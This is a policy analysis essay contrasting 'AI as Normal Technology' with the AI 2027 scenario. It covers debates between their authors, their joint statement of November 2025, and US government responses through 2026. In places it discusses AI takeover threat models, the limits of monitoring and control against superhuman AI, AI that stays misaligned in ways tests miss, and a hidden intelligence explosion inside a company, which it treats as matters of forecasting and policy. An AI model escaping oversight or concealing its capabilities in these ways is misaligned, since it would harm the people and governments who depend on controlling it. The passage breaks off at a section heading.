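Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual picture of superintelligence, which places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a human and a future AI on a single scale. They object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species this way, let alone measure it. Modern people barely differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI rather than with people alone, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent.

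The objection to a single scale of intelligence is sound, but a forecast of superintelligence needs only the claim that AI will outperform the best people at nearly every task. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the comparison with people who use AI also fails in some areas. In chess, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about how many important tasks resemble chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think few do, and they have made predictions about forecasting and persuasion that could prove them wrong.

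### Self-improvement and the limits outside the machine

The original essay devotes little space to recursive self-improvement. This surprised Scott Alexander, who treated the topic as a central point of dispute in his rebuttal. The guide attributes the brief treatment to Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, and that an AI therefore cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, new medical knowledge requires trials on people and new economic knowledge requires experiments on societies, and societies will not and should not let AI developers run as many of these as they like.

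A standard formula from computing makes the argument more exact. If AI can speed up a share *s* of a project by a factor of *k*, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials. Even if all the design work ran fifty times faster, the multiplier OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, the drug would still take just over eight years. But the argument could fail for AI research, which happens largely on computers and so may have fewer outside limits than almost any other field. If 90 per cent of that work can run fifty times faster, the formula gives an overall speedup of more than eight times, and ten months of research take about five weeks.

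Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for doubt in 2025 was that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They expected automation to take over AI research gradually. This part of their case has been challenged the most. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the leading American labs would automate large parts of their research, and that within a year or two their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. However, *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

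According to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis of "AI as Normal Technology" is more likely to fail if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried, because he thought no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument about jobs does not address what a company could do with such a system before anyone else had it.

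### Policy when experts disagree

The last part of the essay assumes that experts will go on disagreeing. Economists often deal with uncertainty by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI catastrophes. Car insurers can estimate risks from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record of AI takeovers, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that people with different values can accept and that do little harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

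Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2 per cent of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more observation settled the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, because the risk might really be zero and research could help to show whether it is. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance with seven years to spare, whereas the most informative evidence about a dangerous AI might come from building one.

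"AI as Normal Technology" makes practical proposals for gathering evidence. Governments would pay for research on how criminals actually use AI, since the AI Incident Database depends on news coverage. They would require reports on AI's uses and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would change a decision. They would also consider how any other policy affects what people can learn about AI. Open-weight models, for example, make independent safety research easier but make it harder to monitor how people use them.

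"AI as Normal Technology" centres its policy programme on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor take the term from Marchant and Stevens, who contrast it with analysing risks in advance, taking precautions and holding companies liable for damage. Resilience measures have to be in place before anything goes wrong. If a company's model weights leak and anyone can use them to write convincing phishing emails, a resilient society would already have mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff. The model itself is a poor place to stop the attack, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against AI-assisted bioweapons by screening purchases of dangerous materials.

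They sort the measures into four groups:

- general protection for society, including a free press and fair labour markets
- the groundwork for later decisions, such as research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- direct defences such as early warning systems, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that spread power, including open model releases, competition and several regulators instead of one

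Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies that are useful however AI develops. The last group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue those policies cautiously and stay ready to change course. This is the weakest point in the programme, because nobody can undo an open model release the way a government can repeal a competition rule. Governments may therefore be unable to change course on the measure that matters most.

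The law scholar Paul Ohm raised a different concern in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, in June 2026. He thinks "AI as Normal Technology" relies too much on resilience as a catch-all and too little on confronting the few investors who profit from AI. Early warning systems and research grants do not take power away from anyone. But he agrees with the paper that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology.

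### Why they oppose nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on who can have powerful AI would fail, and would do damage even where they partly worked. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods. The cost of training a given model keeps falling, so inspectors would have to watch a growing number of smaller data centres. Criminals could ignore a licensing rule. A society that relied on the limits would also be badly prepared when someone stole a model's weights.

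The restrictions would do damage by concentrating control of AI in a few companies. Worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a widely shared AI model poses a similar danger. Only employees of those few companies would have the access needed for deep safety research. Central control could also make the models more powerful. A developer that trusts its model more than it trusts its customers may let the model read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Each such step gives the AI more information and authority, which the restrictions were meant to prevent.

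These arguments are strongest against a permanent ban. A temporary restriction only has to last until defenders fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and a few months might be enough for some of them. The arguments are also weaker for the most advanced models, because the first company to train one may need resources that few others have, even if the same model becomes cheap to train later.

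"AI as Normal Technology" claims more broadly that drastic measures would make things "much worse" if AI is normal. In that world, the gravest problems are likely to be inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, all of which come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. A government that put AI in the hands of a few approved companies would strengthen some of those organisations. Someone who fears a takeover can accept all this and still prefer drastic measures, because extinction, unlike a monopoly, is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has a sound estimate of that risk, but a government that avoids drastic measures is also accepting a risk it cannot estimate.

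"AI as Normal Technology" still calls for government action. It favours rules for each industry, taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Some rules would speed up adoption. A 2000 American law that validated electronic signatures helped online commerce grow, and drone use rose quickly after regulators set clear requirements in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in training, open data and the electricity grid, which become more valuable as automation spreads. They also want public agencies to adopt AI carefully, to avoid failures like New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law.

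### Companies, scholars and the press

Business readers were receptive to the economic half of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that industry strategists who already shared their view had begun to doubt it because of the hype, and that the essay gave them a framework that supported what they were seeing at work.

Press attention grew in the summer of 2025. Three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed the essay in depth within about a month, one co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* also covered it. Klein interviewed Narayanan in October 2026, and the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) call the essay "extremely influential". By the time of the Seoul keynote, the authors' newsletter had more than 75,000 readers, according to the conference's page for Narayanan.

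Scholars have used the phrase in ways its authors might not choose. Ohm thought it could become a slogan for legal academics, and liked that it covers people who disagree with much of the essay. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to intellectual historians, called the public's adoption of generative AI so normal that it was "boring even". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objected to calling AI normal at all.

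OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought. One holds that AI is like "normal technology" and conventional policy works, and the other that superintelligence will arrive too fast for ordinary regulation to handle. OpenAI wanted a "resilience ecosystem" in either case, comparable to the field of cybersecurity. It also argued that AI at roughly its 2025 level should spread everywhere with minimal additional regulation, and should not face different rules in 50 states. Narayanan and Kapoor share OpenAI's interest in resilience and diffusion, but they had cited the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures as a sign that regulation was keeping up, and they wanted several regulators rather than one.

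## Debates between the authors and their joint statement

Kokotajlo and Narayanan were arguing in public before either AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" existed. In November 2024, they were guests on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, a podcast that brings together experts who disagree to look for common ground. A year later, members of both teams signed a list of measures they wanted governments to take, although they still disagreed about nearly everything beyond 2030.

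### Two debates in the spring of 2025

On 6 May 2025, Lifland and Kapoor debated online at the invitation of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy. In the group's announcement, *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, MacKenzie asked whether superhuman AI was close to a turning point or whether treating AI as humanlike was distorting policy.

According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, neither Kapoor nor Lifland expected artificial general intelligence to arrive overnight. Kapoor stressed how uneven AI's abilities were and expected industries to need decades to reorganise around it. Lifland conceded that this was plausible, but thought it much more likely that AI would soon do a remote worker's job far faster than a person. Kapoor also expected people to keep the work of monitoring and checking AI, but Lifland thought AIs would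 soon take that over too. Both wanted more transparency about what models can do and a government better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated a month later on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. Kokotajlo agreed, because in AI 2027 the economy hardly changes until 2028. But he thought superintelligent AI could then automate the economy in about a year. He based this on how quickly American factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and on his impression that SpaceX works about five times faster than Boeing. Narayanan answered that a faster surgeon does little to speed up a hospital, because the delays move elsewhere.

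Kokotajlo and Narayanan also disagreed about when to intervene. Narayanan wanted the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI to limit its power, and thought that liability would push them to do so. A Canadian court had already made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. If a society ever put AI in charge of factories and gave it legal authority, he said, "we've already lost". Kokotajlo replied that by then the president would be insisting on beating China and nobody would listen to a professor's warnings, so governments had to act before any company built superintelligence. This may be the most practical disagreement for officials, because Kokotajlo's view requires people in government who can see what a few AI companies are doing internally, while Narayanan's requires capable regulators in every industry.

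Narayanan worried that AI 2027 would encourage the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo called this his "number one concern" about the scenario, but he had gambled that AI companies would cite competition with China anyway and that a public warning would do more good than harm. He conceded that he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away, because that would give safety research time to mature. Narayanan, in turn, agreed that the world would be in a bad place if AI capabilities sped up massively and research on controlling AI did not.

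### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander's rebuttal, which the AI Futures Project published that summer, disputes six claims in the Knight Institute essay. The first is that advanced AI will spread slowly. Two days before he began writing, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". Millions of people went on using it. Alexander concluded that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious. He cited one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. AI 2027 also requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI early.

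Alexander next disputed the idea that AI must learn slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars took two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he blamed the delay on how inefficiently AI learned from data, which could improve. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted this. He said beginners lean and steer correctly without instruction, perhaps because evolution gave them abilities that engineers can't easily copy.

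On superintelligence, Alexander argued that nobody needs an exact scale of intelligence to know that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew. He accepted that auditing, monitoring and similar controls would help while AI remained near the human level, mainly by buying time. He thought that using them against a much more capable AI would be like using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. He wanted developers to pay attention to AI's goals too, just as spy agencies with excellent computer security still worry about whether their staff are loyal.

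The last two objections concern risks that are uncertain or far off. Narayanan and Kapoor had called an AI takeover "speculative", unlike nuclear war, because the true risk might be zero. Alexander replied that nobody has a firm figure for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent. He also recalled that in early 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. He admitted that AI was a harder case, but said the difference was only one of degree. He added that even if the danger is 50 years away, early action could still help, as it would have with antibiotic resistance.

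In an appendix, Alexander rejected the essay's account of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restricting open models would concentrate AI in a few companies. Alexander replied that he knew of almost nobody who wanted to ban open models and leave those companies alone. He expected the companies' own AI to become dangerous first, so he would restrict them directly, or restrict countries through treaties, which might help open developers compete. His reply addresses the charge of favouring big companies but is weaker on the risk of monopoly, because a rule that only the largest firms can afford to follow may still protect them from smaller rivals. Alexander described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

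### Did he mistake the cruxes?

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that Alexander mostly talked past them because the disagreements he treated as decisive were not the ones they did. For example, recursive self-improvement was central to his case but not to theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the two sides talking past each other was forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at predicting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to perfect this skill on the African savannah. Narayanan and Kapoor meant that good teams with simple software already extract nearly everything the available data can reveal, and that better tools, including AI, would improve the teams too. They had never claimed that biology set the limit.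 Their complaint is fair about the savannah remark but less fair to the rest of Alexander's argument. He describes how individual experts, then "superforecasters", then teams with software each beat the previous best, and asks why progress should stop there.

The two sides disagreed about how fast AI was spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to figures like Alexander's by distinguishing access to AI from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

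These numbers are a good reply on adoption by doctors and office workers, but they don't address Alexander's point that AI companies adopt their own newest models immediately, with few regulations to slow them. AI 2027 depends on little other adoption before 2028, so he had found a real crux, whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor saw it as one.

### The workshop that looked for a disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Larsen and Kapoor attended, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues later recalled spending two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and that everyone was surprised when they found none. The organisers' report, *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026),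 gives the length as a day and a half.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could unfold:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and obstacles soon fall.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to keep the process accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, while the tasks it cannot do hold back the whole, as the computing formula of that name predicts.
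- **Expanding pie.** Research moves quickly, but new kinds of work keep appearing that only people can do.

Slow and fast progress would look much alike in the early stages, since in both cases AI does a growing share of the work and research gets somewhat faster. This helps explain why the participants could agree about the next few years, but it also makes evidence hard to interpret. When an AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could see a basic weakness, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software that engineers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing for one.

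An experiment the following summer ran into the same difficulty. In their statement of November 2025, the two sides had promised to develop measures that could distinguish between the futures they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor then helped start CRUX, a project that gives AI long, messy tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that conversations with Kokotajlo and others informed the project. In the experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 each to spend on running the model. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

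The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism by adding caveats. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time.

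Narayanan and Kapoor could read this as a bottleneck that coding skill doesn't remove. But in AI 2027, Agent-3 also automates coding while still weak at choosing experiments, and that weakness lasts only a few months. The result fits both accounts, so a better test would measure how quickly such weaknesses disappear from one model to the next.

### What they jointly expect

Kapoor and colleagues published the joint statement in Asterisk Magazine on 12 November 2025. Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen took part for AI 2027. The first five of its eleven points are forecasts:

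1. **AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI.** When AI automates one task, people will move to another, and industries will adopt it gradually.
2. **Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal.** Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its arrival within a decade would mean their framework had failed.
3. **AI will soon master most existing benchmarks.** The signatories thought it could outscore human experts on the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, and many tests had already reached that point by mid-2026.
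4. **AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived.** None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029.
5. **AI will matter at least as much as the internet.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to follow a similar path, while the AI 2027 side expects something far more important to come soon afterwards.

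Part of this agreement comes from the wording. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 can both sign the first point. Several forecasts are also only about what is possible, so signing them commits nobody to much. The AI 2027 side agreed to the fourth point "only barely", since Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030 by then, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

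The signatories also drew different conclusions from the same expected test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an AI could beat every expert on a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 side accepted that there was a gap between test scores and practical ability but thought it was smaller, and treated some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI was to automating research.

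### What they jointly want governments to do

The other six points concern policy, although the sixth begins with a shared judgement that nobody has yet solved the problem of misaligned AI. Kapoor and colleagues give each side's separate reasons for only some of the measures, so the other reasons below are based on each side's arguments elsewhere.

| Agreed measure | AI 2027 side's reason | Narayanan and Kapoor's reason | Same reason? |
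|---|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research | Other controls will fail as AI becomes far superhuman | It is a useful addition to other controls | No |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Nobody can yet show that an AI is safe enough | People should keep such power for themselves | Only for today's AI |
| Require transparency and independent audits | Outsiders must be able to see a takeoff beginning | Better evidence reduces uncertainty about AI | Partly |
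| Protect whistleblowers | Staff may be the only people who see the danger | Early warnings help society to respond | Mostly |
| Create safe harbours for outside researchers | More people can look for dangerous flaws | Safety research should not depend on a few companies | Mostly |
| Build expertise in government | Officials must recognise a takeoff in time | Officials must organise defences across society | Partly |
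| Encourage diffusion | Use brings benefits and reveals AI's weaknesses | Use brings benefits and strengthens defenders | Yes, until strong AGI |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | They expect rapid self-improvement | Secrecy prevents oversight, even if progress is slow | On secrecy, not on likelihood |

Besides agreeing on funding for alignment research, the signatories expect AI to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. They therefore would not let current AI run data centres, control nuclear weapons or make government decisions by itself. But the AI 2027 side adds in a footnote that it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities once researchers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan saw handing over that kind of power as the mistake to avoid. The two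 sides could therefore support the same ban now but disagree later about whether to repeal it.

Transparency looks like the easiest measure for both sides to support, because each expects the information to help its case or correct its mistakes. The signatories want governments to require it, but participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory and whether companies should report to officials or to the public. Some participants who had worked in government feared that strict rules would put lawyers in charge of what companies now share informally.

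Whistleblower protection would cover employees who report dangerous but legal conduct. Most existing laws protect those who report illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues note, but a company could automate its research at a dangerous speed without breaking any law. California's SB 53 included protections designed for staff at leading AI companies. A safe harbour similarly protects outsiders, who may need to break a company's terms of service to test whether its model is safe.

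The agreement on diffusion is more surprising, since faster spread of AI might seem to favour one account. The signatories argue that wider use would bring benefits, teach people about AI's risks and help defenders against cyberattacks, but they reject "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". On AI 2027's premises, however, the case for wider use weakens as AI approaches strong AGI, because each new use could give a misaligned system more influence.

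In the last point, the signatories ask governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion and want the public to learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents. They do not say what a government should do if it finds such an explosion. They also leave out licensing, open-weight models and any treaty to slow AI down, and the two accounts imply different policies on all three.

### Common policy without a middle ground

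Two months before the statement appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is surprisingly hard to find a coherent position between the two accounts. They described each account as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support each other, so someone who borrows from both may end up with contradictory beliefs. If their own view was wrong, they thought it was more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They added that anyone looking for a moderate position might find that theirs already was one, since it compares AI to electricity.

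The argument counts against some compromises, such as planning for the average of the two timelines. Suppose an official gives AI 2027 a 30 per cent chance of being right, and expects a transformation in two years if it is and in 30 years if it is not. The average wait is about 22 years, but neither account predicts anything special for that date. A plan built around it would come about 20 years too late if AI 2027 is right and about eight years early if it is not.

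But the official in this example is unsure which account is true, which is different from believing contradictory parts of both. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. The joint statement describes another mixed position, roughly the one the AI 2027 side holds, in which AI stays normal for years and then stops being normal as strong AGI approaches. The claim that there is no middle ground therefore holds for the causes each side considers decisive, but not for every position in between.

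People can agree on a policy while keeping different forecasts. Someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who wants better evidence about ordinary harms can both vote for the same audit, because it serves both purposes. The two sides' shared expectations for the next few years also help, because they leave time for measures that start small.

This kind of agreement is impossible when a measure would help if one side's forecast is right but do harm if the other's is. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is such a measure, and no wording would let both sides support it for their own reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments should begin with the easier measures, though even these would be hard to carry out. They wrote that if those failed, there was little hope for the far more radical measures sought by people worried about imminent superintelligence.

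## The White House and federal agencies

The clearest link between either account and the White House is one remark by Vice President JD Vance in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat interviewed him at the American embassy in Rome, and the podcast came out on 21 May, six days after the one with Kokotajlo. Douthat described Vance as the administration's point person on AI, so Vance's reading matters more than most people's.

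### What Vance said about AI 2027 and a pause

Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had made "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". According to the transcript, Vance said a few minutes later, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. Vance did not name Kokotajlo or AI 2027, but it is safe to assume he meant them, because Douthat had questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario the week before.

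This counts as exposure on the four grades of uptake, and the citation is so indirect that a search for the title would miss it. Vance did not say how much he had read or whether he believed it. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* introduced the scenario as one "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". That is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about influence.

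Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He hoped Pope Leo XIV would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was not equipped to provide.

When Douthat raised the idea of a pause, Vance treated it as an option with a serious practical obstacle rather than dismissing it outright. That obstacle differed from the one in AI 2027, where the American president refuses a pause. Vance also had his own reasons to worry about losing time. In an interview with The Blaze, he put the American lead at 12 months, "maybe two years", and warned that the country might never regain it once lost.

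Vance's economic views were much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He told Douthat that technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, citing bank tellers, whose numbers grew after the cash machine arrived. He thought truck drivers might sleep more and spend their time on the last mile of a delivery. He agreed with Douthat that this implied a relatively slow pace of change. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* objected that bank-teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, and that driverless taxis already handle the last mile.

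Vance had made the same case before either text was published. At a summit in March 2025, he rejected the idea that advanced AI would displace workers on a large scale, according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). AI 2027 evidently did not change his view of the economy. The darker worries he expressed in Rome were about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots and a world in which "there is no cybersecurity" and no bank account is safe.

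### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens with a race for global dominance similar to the one in AI 2027. In that scenario, a country wins by building superintelligence first, whereas in the plan it wins by persuading companies, armed forces and allies to use its technology. The White House expected the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

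The recommendations point in both directions:

| Recommendation | Closer account | Why the match proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Help hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI faster | Normal technology | Businesses had long complained about the same obstacles |
| Encourage open-weight models | Normal technology | The stated aim includes making American models a global standard |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Normal technology | The Biden administration had already introduced a screening framework |
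| Test leading models for cyber and weapons risks | AI 2027 | A federal institute had worked on such tests since 2023 |
| Fund research on understanding and controlling AI | AI 2027 | The stated reason is that the armed forces need predictable systems |
| Enforce export controls on chips more strictly | AI 2027 | The main controls date from 2022 |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that the country gains when AI spreads widely, and the fourth on the assumption that the most advanced models may soon be dangerous in themselves. But the official reasons would all still hold if a fast takeoff were impossible, because a model can help someone attack a power station without being able to improve itself. The plan therefore doesn't get the highest grade for uptake of AI 2027.

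The plan also differs from the essay, though both are concerned with adoption. The White House treats slow adoption as a fault and blames it on distrust, complicated regulation and unclear standards. Narayanan and Kapoor think some delay is healthy because a hospital, for example, should test a tool before relying on it.

Some officials explicitly rejected the idea of a fast takeoff. On 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said the leading models had similar abilities, contrary to the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. That year, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, also dismissed the notion of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

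Sacks clearly knew the argument that AI 2027 dramatises, but it had circulated for years, so he may have learned it elsewhere. His evidence against it, that public models were similar, was weak because public models show little about what a company is using internally, and because nobody in AI 2027 pulls far ahead until 2027.

### Mythos and the spring of 2026

The White House became much more worried in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a call a week before the release with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies. The two officials asked how secure the companies' models were and how to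 respond to cyberattacks.

A *Wall Street Journal* report, reposted by SarkariForms, describes what may have been the same call. Vance was alarmed that such models could attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants in ways local governments could not handle. The *Journal* traced his concern partly to a White House briefing on the newest models. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* presents this as a change for Vance, who had championed deregulation.

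On the day Anthropic disclosed Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems (Miami Herald, 2026). This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defenders, but the new model was reason enough to act, even for officials who had not read their essay.

Even Sacks judged the cyber threat to be "more on the real side", though he said on a podcast that one should always ask whether Anthropic was scaring people as a tactic, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*. His reasoning, which requires no belief in superintelligence, was that models that write better code also find more bugs, including security holes.

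Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Jack Clark of Anthropic told Boak and O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese open-weight models would match them a year to a year and a half later. If Clark was right, holding back one model could at most delay the problem.

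### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Anthropic withdrawal gives other companies a reason to seek permission before a release even without a formal requirement.

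The scenario and these measures are both based on the view that the government should be able to stop a dangerous AI project, but they differ on when the danger arises. The order concerns access before release, so it could miss a model like Agent-4, which does its damage inside OpenBrain. An official who acted on AI 2027's premises would want to see models that a company uses only for its own research, and to know how much of that research the models do.

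The framework's details might show a closer match, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. For now, neither the order nor the withdrawal shows that officials adopted AI 2027's framing. They don't show that officials adopted the framing of "AI as Normal Technology" either, since that essay opposes such restrictions.

The dispute with Anthropic complicates the withdrawal further, because officials already in court against the company may have been readier to act against its models. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September Trump boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things and mocked Amodei as a pretend "perfect little angel".

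### Talks with China

A treaty to slow AI down is the measure that would most clearly follow from AI 2027. On 2 June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit that September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

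Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

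These steps could begin to answer the question Vance raised in Rome, because the United States can hardly coordinate a pause with China if the two governments don't talk. But no official has publicly made that connection, and neither government has announced a limit on training or computing power. Human control of weapons is also an older idea. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An incident channel makes sense under either account, since a cyberattack by an AI agent could start a crisis even without superintelligence.

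Searching official speeches for the word "superintelligence" would also greatly exaggerate AI 2027's influence. By September 2026 the administration was using "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for AI in general. Vance used it in that sense, not AI 2027's, when he complained of "doomerism about AI or super intelligence as we're now calling it".

### Vance's position in late 2026

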